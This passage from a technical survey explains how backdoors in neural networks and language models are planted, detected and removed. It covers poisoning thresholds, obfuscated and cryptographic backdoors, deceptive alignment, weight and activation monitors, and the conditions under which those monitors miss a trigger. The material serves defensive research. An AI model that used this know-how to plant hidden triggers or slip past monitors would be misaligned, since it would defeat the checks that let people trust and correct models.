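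The theorem guarantees that a defender who repeats the attacker's exact procedure does equally well. In the experiments, a defender who trains for yes-or-no answers does almost as well. But on the secret-position rule with ten triggers, fine-tuning does no better than chance, even though checking the positions one by one would almost certainly find the right one.

### How many examples each side needs

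In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5 per cent. The attacker's median size was either equal to the defender's or one step smaller. Successive sizes differ by a factor of about three, so a one-step gap could mean the defender needed anywhere from slightly more examples to ten times as many.

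Kaneko then replaced the true labels with labels the defender could get from the backdoored model. Piccolo, a trigger inversion method, supplied likely triggers, and the model's response to each input served as its label. For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. For three to eight, they required about one more step of data. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5 per cent error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. The test made the defender's job easier in one respect, because Piccolo searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact sentence, which a real defender may not know.

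Kaneko also adapted three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices. For sentence structure, the attacker's accuracy was 86 per cent and the defender's was 84 per cent. The figures were 79 and 80 per cent for writing style, and 90 and 88 per cent for word choices. The attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this gave no protection against a defender with labelled examples.

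### Where the labelled triggers come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative triggers, which full access to the weights doesn't guarantee. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an attack. Ordinary records of a model's use would contain very few triggers if they are rare.

The model's own output may not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) experimented with a language model whose backdoor was triggered by text showing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. In simple cases, the weights may be a better place to start. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovered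 an exact word or word fragment from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models.

A backdoor may not require many poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But those documents were part of the original training data, so repeating the attacker's procedure exactly would require retraining the whole model. Retraining takes polynomial time, but few defenders could afford it.

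A defender who recognises the attacker's output can detect triggers much more easily. The backdoored model already computes the rule, so the defender can run it on any input and check for that output. This needs no labelled examples and works however the attacker installed the backdoor. Kaneko's theorem is therefore most useful when the output looks ordinary, as a wrongly approved loan does. In that case, a defender who learns from an investigation which applications contained triggers can train a separate model to recognise others.

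Reconstructing a rule is also different from discovering that a backdoor exists. A defender with labelled triggers already knows it does. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a bank with only the weights and no reason for suspicion can detect a poisoned model.

### Why random numbers and weights are different

In the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, not the labels. A defender who repeats the training with fresh random numbers gets a network with no trace of the secret. Retraining also removes the backdoor if an attacker added a sparse direction to weights that someone else had already trained. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, because the defender can't repeat the step that planted the backdoor.

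However, a backdoor outside the theorem isn't necessarily hard to reconstruct. In both white-box constructions from 2022, one ordinary input and its triggered version reveal the secret shift. Those constructions hide the backdoor's existence, which doesn't necessarily make its rule hard to learn.

Even the secret-multiplier rule would be easy to reconstruct if an attacker wrote it directly into the weights and the defender could recognise the output. The defender could set one of the 16 numbers to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 in turn, keeping the others at zero. The model's ten responses would give the ten binary digits of one multiplier, so 160 queries would reveal all 16 multipliers.

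These 160 inputs also show why Kaneko requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the test inputs. An attacker who trained a model on them would give it information that is very hard to extract from random examples. A defender with only random examples could not repeat that training. Kaneko did not test whether a language model could learn the full rule this way, but the theorem would not rule it out.

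### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may have no labelled triggers and no way to recognise a bad output. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues study this situation in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, where the defender has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. Their game uses functions that output 0 or 1, all from an agreed class F:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
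2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which case it is.

The random trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

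The attacker also has to commit to f before seeing x*. Suppose F contains every function that outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an original that outputs 1 there, then remove that unusual output by choosing a backdoored function that outputs 1 somewhere else. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random point, along with an unrelated random input.

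### When defence is possible in principle

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of F, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the functions in F can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspicious function and learns a new function from them. The sample has only about 1/(5ε) inputs, so the chance that it includes one where f and f* differ is at most 20 per cent. The new function therefore usually approximates f, even if the defender received f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspicious function, the defender reports a trigger.

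For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees a win at least 98.5 per cent of the time, given enough votes. If ε is instead one in ten thousand, each sample has about 2,000 inputs and the bound gives no guarantee.

No method can do much better. The attacker can make D uniform over d inputs that F can label in every possible way, then label them at random and flip the trigger's label. Every labelling is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the flipped label from the others. f and f* differ only on the trigger, which is 1/d of the inputs.

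*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee therefore covers only backdoors that change the network's output on far fewer than one in a billion ordinary inputs. The trigger must also come from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, but a secret shift like those of Goldwasser and colleagues usually produces an input that would almost never come from that distribution.

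### Learning, defending and obfuscation

The voting method can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, to any desired accuracy and for any D, the defender can use that algorithm instead. So every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

The converse is false, because some classes of functions can be defended against backdoors but not learned. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that is too irregular to learn, but in which any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't find a backdoored function f* close enough to the original f, so the defender wins. The proof gives every algorithm access to a shared random function, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists without one.

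Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a thousand reaches a leaf more than 20 levels down. If f and f* differ on at most one input in 2^60, the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 60. Its depth in f is almost always 20 or less, so its depth in f* is at least 40. This check takes one run of the tree, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone.

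Efficient defence fails for polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that if two behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. It also uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker can "puncture" the key so that it works on every input except x* and reveals nothing useful about the correct output there.

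The original f is an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong output for x*. They look alike because each looks like a third obfuscated circuit, which contains the punctured key and the correct output for x*. The third circuit behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from f* only in the output for x*, and the correct and wrong outputs both look random to someone with only the punctured key.

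The two functions differ on only one of 2^n inputs, where n is the number of input bits, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. As in sparse PCA, only the limits on the defender's computation protect the backdoor.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* uses the same kind of obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in networks that an honest trainer would also have obfuscated. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) build cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that a defender can't trigger the backdoor even after reading the weights, although the change is not completely undetectable. General obfuscation is still "far from practical", according to Bogdanov and colleagues. PSE's *Machina iO*, a 2026 roadmap for an obfuscation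 project, sets a target of at least 64 bits of input, while a single Fashion-MNIST picture has 6,272 bits.

Kaneko argues that obfuscation is no obstacle to reconstructing a poisoned rule, because the attacker doesn't choose the function directly. This is right for a defender with labelled triggers, but it doesn't show that a defender without them would win the game defined by Christiano and colleagues. Their result for learnable classes requires an algorithm that works for every function in the class and every distribution, to any accuracy, whereas a successful poisoning attack shows only that one procedure learned one rule on one distribution to a fixed accuracy.

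Christiano and colleagues designed their game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it recognises that training has ended. ARC acknowledges that the voting defence may not carry over to deceptive alignment, because the trigger there would depend on the system's own reasoning instead of chance, and a newly trained model could develop the same problem. ARC suggests giving the defender a record of how the model was made. In the obfuscation example, a defender with the original key could compute the correct output for x* and see that f* gives the wrong one.

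## Searching weights and activations for a planted direction

A defender without labelled triggers or a record of how the model was made has to look elsewhere for traces of the backdoor. The choice of method depends on what the defender does have.

| The defender has | Method | Trace it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Variance and eigenvalue tests, classifiers trained on other models | Weights that differ from those of clean models |
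| Weights and clean inputs | Trigger inversion | A small change that forces one label on many inputs |
| Training data | Spectral signatures | A group of examples that all differ from the rest in the same way |
| A trusted earlier version | Singular vectors of the weight difference | A change concentrated in a few directions |
| Live inputs | Monitoring activations | An input far outside the normal range |

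Nearly all the measured success rates come from tests on ordinary backdoors, which a model learns from poisoned examples and which no hardness assumption protects.

### Weights alone

The coordinate-variance and largest-eigenvalue tests compare a layer with a noise level that is known exactly only when the layer's weights are random. For a trained layer, the tester needs other models as a baseline.

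TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested such detectors on ordinary backdoors in a series of contests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that computes simple statistics for each weight matrix, such as its mean, norm and largest singular values. A classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored turns these statistics into a suspicion score. The AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 in two malware-detection rounds and 0.95 for language models, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in a third malware round.

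A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread. At an AUC of 0.95, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of backdoored models also flags about 15 per cent of clean ones. In a repository where one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the detector would flag about 150 clean models for every backdoored model in the repository.

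The detector also did worse on larger models when the dataset and trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network with an easy task has many spare weights, so training can spread the backdoor thinly across them. They caution that larger models also give the classifier more features, so it needs more example models to learn from.

Another difficulty is that reordering a layer's neurons changes the weight matrices without changing what the network computes. Sorting each matrix's entries by size removes this variation. For vision transformers trained from random starting weights to read traffic signs, sorting raised the AUC of a simple linear classifier from 0.44 to 0.90. For ResNet models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, whose neurons are already in matching order, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discards each weight's position.

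Some tests instead look for a specific trace in the last layer's weights. If one trigger works on every image, the last layer has to output the target label for a much wider range of activations than usual. When those activations are never negative, the target label's weights tend to add up to an unusually large sum. A tester can compute this sum for each label and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. If nine labels have sums that range from 1.0 to 1.4 and the tenth has a sum of 3.0, the ratio is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8, which would be very unlikely by chance. A backdoor that affects only one source class, like the one designed by Eggen and colleagues, may not leave this trace.

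In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues look for a shortcut from the early layers to a label. They multiply each label's weights in the last layer by the output weights of the first few layers and add up the unusually large results. The test flags a model if the top label's score is more than three standard deviations above the runner-up's. It takes about a minute and needs no images. It easily finds WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels, but it misses triggers that cover a fixed patch. All the models they list have backdoors, so the results don't show how often the test would flag a clean one.

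### Searching for a trigger with clean inputs

Trigger inversion starts from clean inputs and searches for a change that makes the model misbehave. For each label, Neural Cleanse uses the network's gradients to find the smallest change that makes the network classify images as that label. It then compares the sizes of these changes. If nine labels need changes of size 80 to 120 and the tenth needs only 20, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

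The method works best on small patches. A trigger spread faintly over the whole image can have a large total size, so it does not stand out. With ten labels, a defender would have to search 90 ordered pairs of source and target classes to cover backdoors that work on only one source class.

Feature-space methods look for a common effect inside the network instead of a small change to the pixels. FeatureRE searches for a trigger whose activations separate from those of clean inputs. UNICORN trains an image-to-image network to produce the trigger, constraining both the pixels and the activations. SmoothInv needs only one clean image. It averages the classifier's output over many noisy copies of the image, then searches for a change that moves the average towards a chosen label.

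Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, especially on the larger models in later rounds. It requires far more computation than weight statistics but produces a candidate trigger that a defender can test. They therefore suggest using weight statistics to select suspicious models and trigger inversion to check them.

A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural trojans". A search may raise a false alarm by finding one in a clean model, though the weakness may be worth fixing anyway.

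Natural weaknesses also limit a simpler method, which generates adversarial examples from clean images and checks whether the model gives them one label unusually often. Earlier work found that backdoored models often give these examples the attacker's target label. Karayalçin and colleagues found a much weaker effect in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so an even spread would give each label about 1 per cent of the examples. The target label received 1.9 to 4.1 per cent in models with a WaNet backdoor, and only 0.2 per cent in models whose trigger was a faint overlay.

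If a backdoor meets the conditions of a hardness theorem, trigger inversion can't reliably tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The search may still find a trigger, but it would find triggers about as often in clean models.

### Spectral signatures in training data

A defender with the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed spectral signatures for this in 2018. The defender takes all the training examples with one label, records their activations in a late layer and subtracts the average. PCA then finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Poisoned examples share a feature that the others lack, so they should lie far out along this direction. The defender removes the most extreme examples and retrains the model.

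If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and the trigger shifts their activations by a distance Δ, the variance along the shift grows by ε(1 − ε)Δ². For example, suppose one class has 5,000 images, each with 512 activations that have variance 1 in every direction apart from the shift. The largest eigenvalue begins to reveal a spike when the added variance exceeds √(512/5,000), or 0.32. If the trigger shifts activations by 10, then 250 poisoned images add a variance of 4.75, far above this limit. Five poisoned images add only 0.1, so PCA misses them even though the trigger shifts each one by ten standard deviations.

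*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows the same effect in a language model with a backdoor. The paper applied PCA to activations from 626 ordinary prompts mixed with prompts that contained a trigger. PCA separated the two groups with 313 triggered prompts but not with ten. By the formula, the trigger adds about 14 times as much variance in the first mixture as in the second.

This method can't find a backdoor planted through the random numbers or the finished weights, because the training data then contain no poisoned examples. Choudhary and colleagues' threat model excludes defences that operate during training.

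### Subtracting a trusted version

If the defender has an earlier version of the model from a trusted source, subtracting its weights from the current weights leaves only the changes made since then.

Suppose a supplier claims to have added nothing but random noise, with standard deviation 0.005, to one layer of a public model. The layer has 4,096 weight vectors of length 16,384, a size found in large language models. A buyer can check the claim as follows:

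1. Subtract the public weights from the supplied ones, which gives a 16,384 × 4,096 matrix of differences.
2. Compute its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
3. Compare this with the value for pure noise, which is close to 0.005 × (√16,384 + √4,096), or 0.96. It varies by only about 0.001 from one noise matrix to another.

The table shows what the buyer would find if the supplier had also planted a direction. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the planted direction and the leading singular vector. This similarity is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated directions.

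| Spike strength θ | Largest singular value | Match with the planted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | – |
| 1 | 0.96 | near 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.98 |

The test starts to work at θ = √(16,384/4,096) = 2. At θ = 3 the increase is small but well outside chance variation, and at θ = 100 the test also recovers the planted direction almost exactly.

The sparse PCA limit matters for spikes like θ = 1. If the direction has 64 non-zero entries, each planted coordinate has about 1.016 times the background variance, while the largest of the 16,384 noise variances is about 1.10 times the background, so the coordinate test also fails. Exhaustive search could detect the spike, since its limit is roughly θ = 0.6 to 0.8, but there are far too many sets of 64 coordinates to try. Summing the squares of all the differences still gives a small advantage, about 0.14.

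The limit depends on the layer's shape. With only 100 changed weight vectors of the same length, the singular-value test would need θ above about 13. Eggen and colleagues note that an attacker who chooses the layer's dimensions can use this dependence to hide a spike, but that a very uneven shape prevents the network from using all its features.

Most suppliers fine-tune a model instead of adding noise, and honest fine-tuning also concentrates its changes in a few directions. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the leading singular vectors of the weight changes in three public language models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and linked some of these vectors to mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. So a singular value above the noise level disproves the claim that the supplier added only noise, but in a fine-tuned model it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

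A trusted version can still make ordinary backdoors easier to recognise. In the TrojAI tests, subtracting a reference model raised the AUC of the linear weight classifier from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering, and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round. The subtraction made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. In another object-detection round, the classifier performed close to chance with or without the reference, although another team's method reached an AUC of 0.93.

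### Monitoring activations at run time

Singular vectors of a weight difference are more useful for monitoring the model as it runs. Zhong and Raghunathan compute them for two weight matrices in every layer and keep the top 20 from each, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. While the model processes ordinary conversations, their monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If a later conversation produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include the new value.

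Zhong and Raghunathan tested this monitor on language models with ordinary backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered conversations and falsely flagged 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67 per cent of triggered conversations. They attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations, and they got much better results with different words.

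These rates are for the first triggered conversation the monitor checks. Each alarm widens the range, so the same trigger may go unnoticed next time unless someone investigates the first alarm.

If n ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that it sets a new extreme along at least one of them, and so triggers a false alarm, is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1 per cent only after 256,000 conversations. The measured rates are much lower than the bound, partly because an unusual conversation often sets new extremes along several directions at once.

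False alarm rates also depend on which ordinary conversations are used to measure them. The original evaluation of BEAT, a rival method that examines only the model's outputs, measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a more varied set that included attempts to bypass the model's safety training. With false alarms limited to 2 per cent, BEAT caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent of triggered prompts on five models, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7 per cent on each.

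The monitor depends on having the original model. With singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. A weakly planted direction would cause a similar problem even with the original model. At θ = 1 in the numerical example, the leading singular vector is almost unrelated to the planted direction, so there is no reason to expect an unusual activation along that vector.

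A defender can also monitor each coordinate separately, without knowing the planted direction. Suppose the layer's 16,384 input numbers usually have similar sizes, and the trigger changes 64 of them by a total distance equal to the input's length. Each of the 64 then changes by √(16,384/64), or 16, times the usual size of an entry. A monitor that recorded the normal range of every coordinate would detect this even if the direction were well hidden in the weights. An attacker could avoid detection with a smaller change, but the backdoor would then need a stronger spike to have the same effect. The change would also be harder to detect if the direction were sparse only after a rotation, as in the experiments of Choudhary and colleagues.

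Monitoring activations would not work against the random compressing layer of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose trigger leaves the first layer's output almost unchanged. The defender would have to examine the input instead.

### When a triggered input is available

Karayalçin and colleagues show that a defender who knows the trigger can find the backdoor's direction in a model's activations. They recorded a vision transformer's activations on pairs of clean and triggered images and averaged the differences, which gave one direction per layer. They tested 33 models with ordinary backdoors, using the most representative layer of each. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the models give 93.7 per cent of them the attacker's label on average, nearly as many as the trigger itself did. Removing the direction from the weights reduced the trigger's average success rate from 97.7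 to 6.7 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The same method would reveal a planted sparse direction, and the defender could then check the weights for extra variance along it, as with the random ReLU network. Even a rough estimate of the direction would be enough. In the numerical example with θ = 1, if the estimate's cosine similarity with the true direction were only 0.3, the weights would still have an extra variance of 0.09 along the estimate, which is about four standard deviations.

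### What a hardness proof rules out

A hardness proof applies to every efficient test that uses only the model and the other information the defender is allowed, including tests nobody has invented yet. This includes classifiers trained on simulated attacks, since the defender can run the attack any number of times with new secrets. But the proof applies only when the clean reference, the spike strength and the layer size all meet the theorem's conditions.

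The proof still holds for a defender who has the original weights and clean training data, because a sparse PCA tester can supply both without knowing the planted direction. But the tester can't make a triggered input without knowing that direction, so the proof doesn't apply to a defender who has a triggered input or a log showing how the trainer chose the direction.

The proof also covers only the model, so a bank could still catch the first altered loan application by checking incoming applications for unusual values.

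## Removing or preventing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor even if it is provably undetectable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give methods that provably remove backdoors from some kinds of model, using only the model's answers to queries. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

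### What counts as secure removal

A mitigator is an algorithm that queries the suspicious model and may also draw labelled examples. A global mitigator outputs a complete new model, while a local one takes a single input and outputs only its label. If the supplied model is accurate enough on average, a secure mitigator has to meet two conditions:

- Its output is also accurate on average.
- Its output is almost the same as that of a "canonical" model, which depends on the task and the data but not on the supplied model.

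For global mitigators, "almost the same" can mean a negligible total variation distance. For local mitigators that predict numbers, it means that on every input, including any the attacker chooses, the prediction is within some δ of the canonical one, except with negligible probability.

The output may still be wrong on some inputs, but the attacker has almost no control over which ones. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with enough labelled data could always do that.

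The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy on labelled examples. The methods also assume that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, which the defender may have to take on trust.

### Asking about random inputs instead

The methods rely on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A problem has this property if the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

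Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user can compute x + y by drawing a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then using it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gives the wrong sum when given x and y directly.

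A backdoored model is similar, because it is right on most inputs and wrong on the few that the attacker chooses. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the idea to models that predict a number, assuming that the correct prediction is close to a linear function and that inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region. To get a prediction for an input x*, the defender does the following:

1. Draw a random point x from the region.
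2. Draw a second point x′ on the line that runs from x* through x to the edge of the region. Choose its distance from x* so that x′, taken alone, is also spread evenly over the region.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two predictions back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points, discard pairs that are too close together, and take the median result.

Suppose the correct prediction at distance r from x* is 5 + 2r, but the attacker has made the model predict 50 at x*. At distances 0.9 and 0.8, the model predicts 6.8 and 6.6. The prediction falls by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, so extending the line another 0.8 to x* gives 6.6 − 1.6 = 5. The defender never queries the model at x*. If the model is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs, fewer than a third of the remaining pairs contain a bad prediction, so the median is reliable.

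Extending the line magnifies small errors, which is the method's main weakness. In 100 dimensions, half of the random points lie more than 99.3 per cent of the way to the edge, so x and x′ are usually close together and far from x*. Under the theorem, errors can grow by a factor of up to 20n in n dimensions. For a final error of at most 0.1 with n = 100, the supplied model must be within 0.00005 of the correct value on 99 per cent of inputs.

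Each prediction takes 640 × s queries, where s is a security parameter, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as s grows. For s = 20, that is 12,800 queries, regardless of the number of dimensions, n. The method needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear model requires at least about n. A defender with a few hundred labelled examples and 100 dimensions would do better to fit a new model.

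A refined version uses labelled examples to estimate and subtract the attacker's bias. Ignoring constants, errors then grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n, or about 63 instead of 100 when n = 100. The method also extends to polynomials, but for degree 2 and n = 100, the constants in the proof allow errors to grow by a factor of about four billion.

### Rebuilding a rule from its large coefficients

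The global mitigator works on inputs of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of the values in some subset of positions. The weights are called Fourier coefficients.

Suppose an application has 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and the correct decision is the majority of three of them, a, b and c. If yes is written as +1 and no as −1, the decision equals (a + b + c − abc)/2. Four coefficients therefore have size 0.5, and the coefficient of every other product of entries is zero. An attacker who changes the decision on 0.1 per cent of inputs can shift each coefficient by at most 0.002, so the same four remain much larger than the rest whichever inputs the attacker chose.

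The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds these coefficients by querying the model, without trying all 2^1,000 subsets. The defender then re-estimates the four values from labelled examples. With 1,000 examples, each estimate is typically within about 0.03 of the true value, which is close enough to recover the correct decision on every input. The supplied model affects the result only through the list of subsets, and any sufficiently accurate model would almost certainly produce the same list.

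The theorem requires evenly distributed inputs and true coefficients that are all either zero or at least some size τ. The supplied model can be wrong on at most a share (τ/12)² of inputs, which is one in 576 for the majority rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that the method is faster than learning from scratch for rules that combine up to log₂ n entries at a time. The mitigator takes polynomial time, while known methods for learning such rules from random examples take longer. But with 1,024 entries, τ can be as small as 2/1,024, and the supplied model can then be wrong on only about one input in 38 million.

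This approach needs the correct labels to have some structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, querying the model is no better than collecting a similar number of labelled examples. Nobody has shown that photographs or loan applications have a suitable structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

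### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing requires fewer assumptions about the task. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and averages the scores. A small shift of the input hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it hardly changes the average.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider models whose scores lie between −1 and 1. They state that if the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, a trigger of length λ changes the average score by at most about 3.8λ/σ. Their printed proof drops a term in expanding a square, but the result is still true. The total variation distance between the noise distributions with and without the trigger gives a better bound of about 0.8λ/σ. Both bounds hold for any such model, even one designed maliciously.

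Keeping the change below 0.25 therefore requires noise of about 3.2λ per coordinate, so the defender needs to know an upper limit on the trigger's length. An attacker who knows σ can design a longer trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could also make their signature backdoor survive the noise.

More noise also makes the model less sensitive to differences that it should respond to. In the random ReLU example, ordinary inputs have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart. Enough noise to neutralise a trigger of length 2 would also keep the scores of all ordinary inputs within 0.25 of one another.

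By the 2022 theorem, if the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions. Suppose each of the d entries lies between −1 and 1, so the furthest inputs are 2√d apart. For the correct score to cover the whole range from −1 to 1, L must be at least 1/√d, so the bound is at least 2σ. Keeping the bound to 0.2 requires a σ of at most 0.1, which protects only against triggers shorter than about 0.03, even though a single entry can change by 2.

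The paper's example avoids this by setting L to d^(−3/4). For d = 10,000, the correct score would then vary by at most 0.2 over all possible inputs. Real models may lose much less accuracy than the bound allows, and the defender can measure the loss on labelled examples. Estimating the average to within 0.1 takes about 1,000 runs of the model per input, and to within 0.01 about 100,000.

Smoothing doesn't stop the periodic backdoor in random Fourier features either. Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise multiplies it by e^(−2π²σ²‖g‖²), where ‖g‖ is the length of the neuron's weight vector. This length is nearly the same for every neuron, so smoothing shrinks every activation by about the same factor. With d = 10,000 and σ = 0.005, scores fall to about 0.7 per cent of their original size, but the trigger still reverses their sign. The theorem still holds because the scores with and without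 the trigger are both close to zero. Smoothing would help only if the defender treated such small scores as no answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that smoothing queries the model only near the input x*, so an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. Their own methods query points across the whole data distribution. Smoothing also doesn't help against the random compressing layer, whose trigger is harmful because it leaves the output unchanged.

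### Certifying the random numbers

The white-box backdoors in random ReLU networks, random Fourier features and compressing layers all require the trainer to choose the first layer's random weights dishonestly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol.

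A simple coin-flipping protocol works as follows:

1. Each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the string without revealing it.
2. Once all the commitments are public, each server reveals its string, and the others check it against the fingerprint.
3. The servers combine the strings bit by bit. A bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 in that position.

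If at least one server is honest, the result is random, because the others had to commit before seeing the honest server's string. But a dishonest server that sees the result first can refuse to reveal its string and demand a new round. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) discusses the same problem for the random numbers a language model uses to generate text, and assumes a limit on retries that outsiders can audit.

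The random Fourier backdoor shows why the limit matters. In the earlier example, each neuron's inner product with the trigger must be within 0.0001 of a half-integer, which happens by chance once in 5,000 draws. A trainer who could reject individual weight vectors would need about 50 million draws to plant the backdoor in 10,000 neurons, which is easy for a computer. If the trainer could reject only whole layers, each attempt would succeed with probability about 10^−37,000.

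The client can therefore choose one short seed and require the trainer to expand it into the whole first layer with a standard generator. In these three networks the first layer never changes during training, so the client can regenerate it from the seed and compare it with the delivered weights. This check needs no cryptographic proof of training.

Getting two machines to produce the same random numbers from a seed can be hard. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a scheme in which the trainer and an auditor share a seed for the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. On different graphics processors (GPUs), one standard random-number function gave identical results only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, so the researchers had to build longer lists from shorter ones.

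### Proving that training followed the rules

Certified random numbers don't stop a trainer from changing the data, the training program or the finished weights. A proof of training covers more of the process. The trainer commits to the data and the weights, then proves cryptographically that running the agreed program on that data produced those weights. The table shows what each measure would stop.

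| Backdoor | Certified random numbers | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in a random first layer | Stop it | Stops it only if the random numbers are also certified |
| Signature check added to the network | No effect | Stops it |
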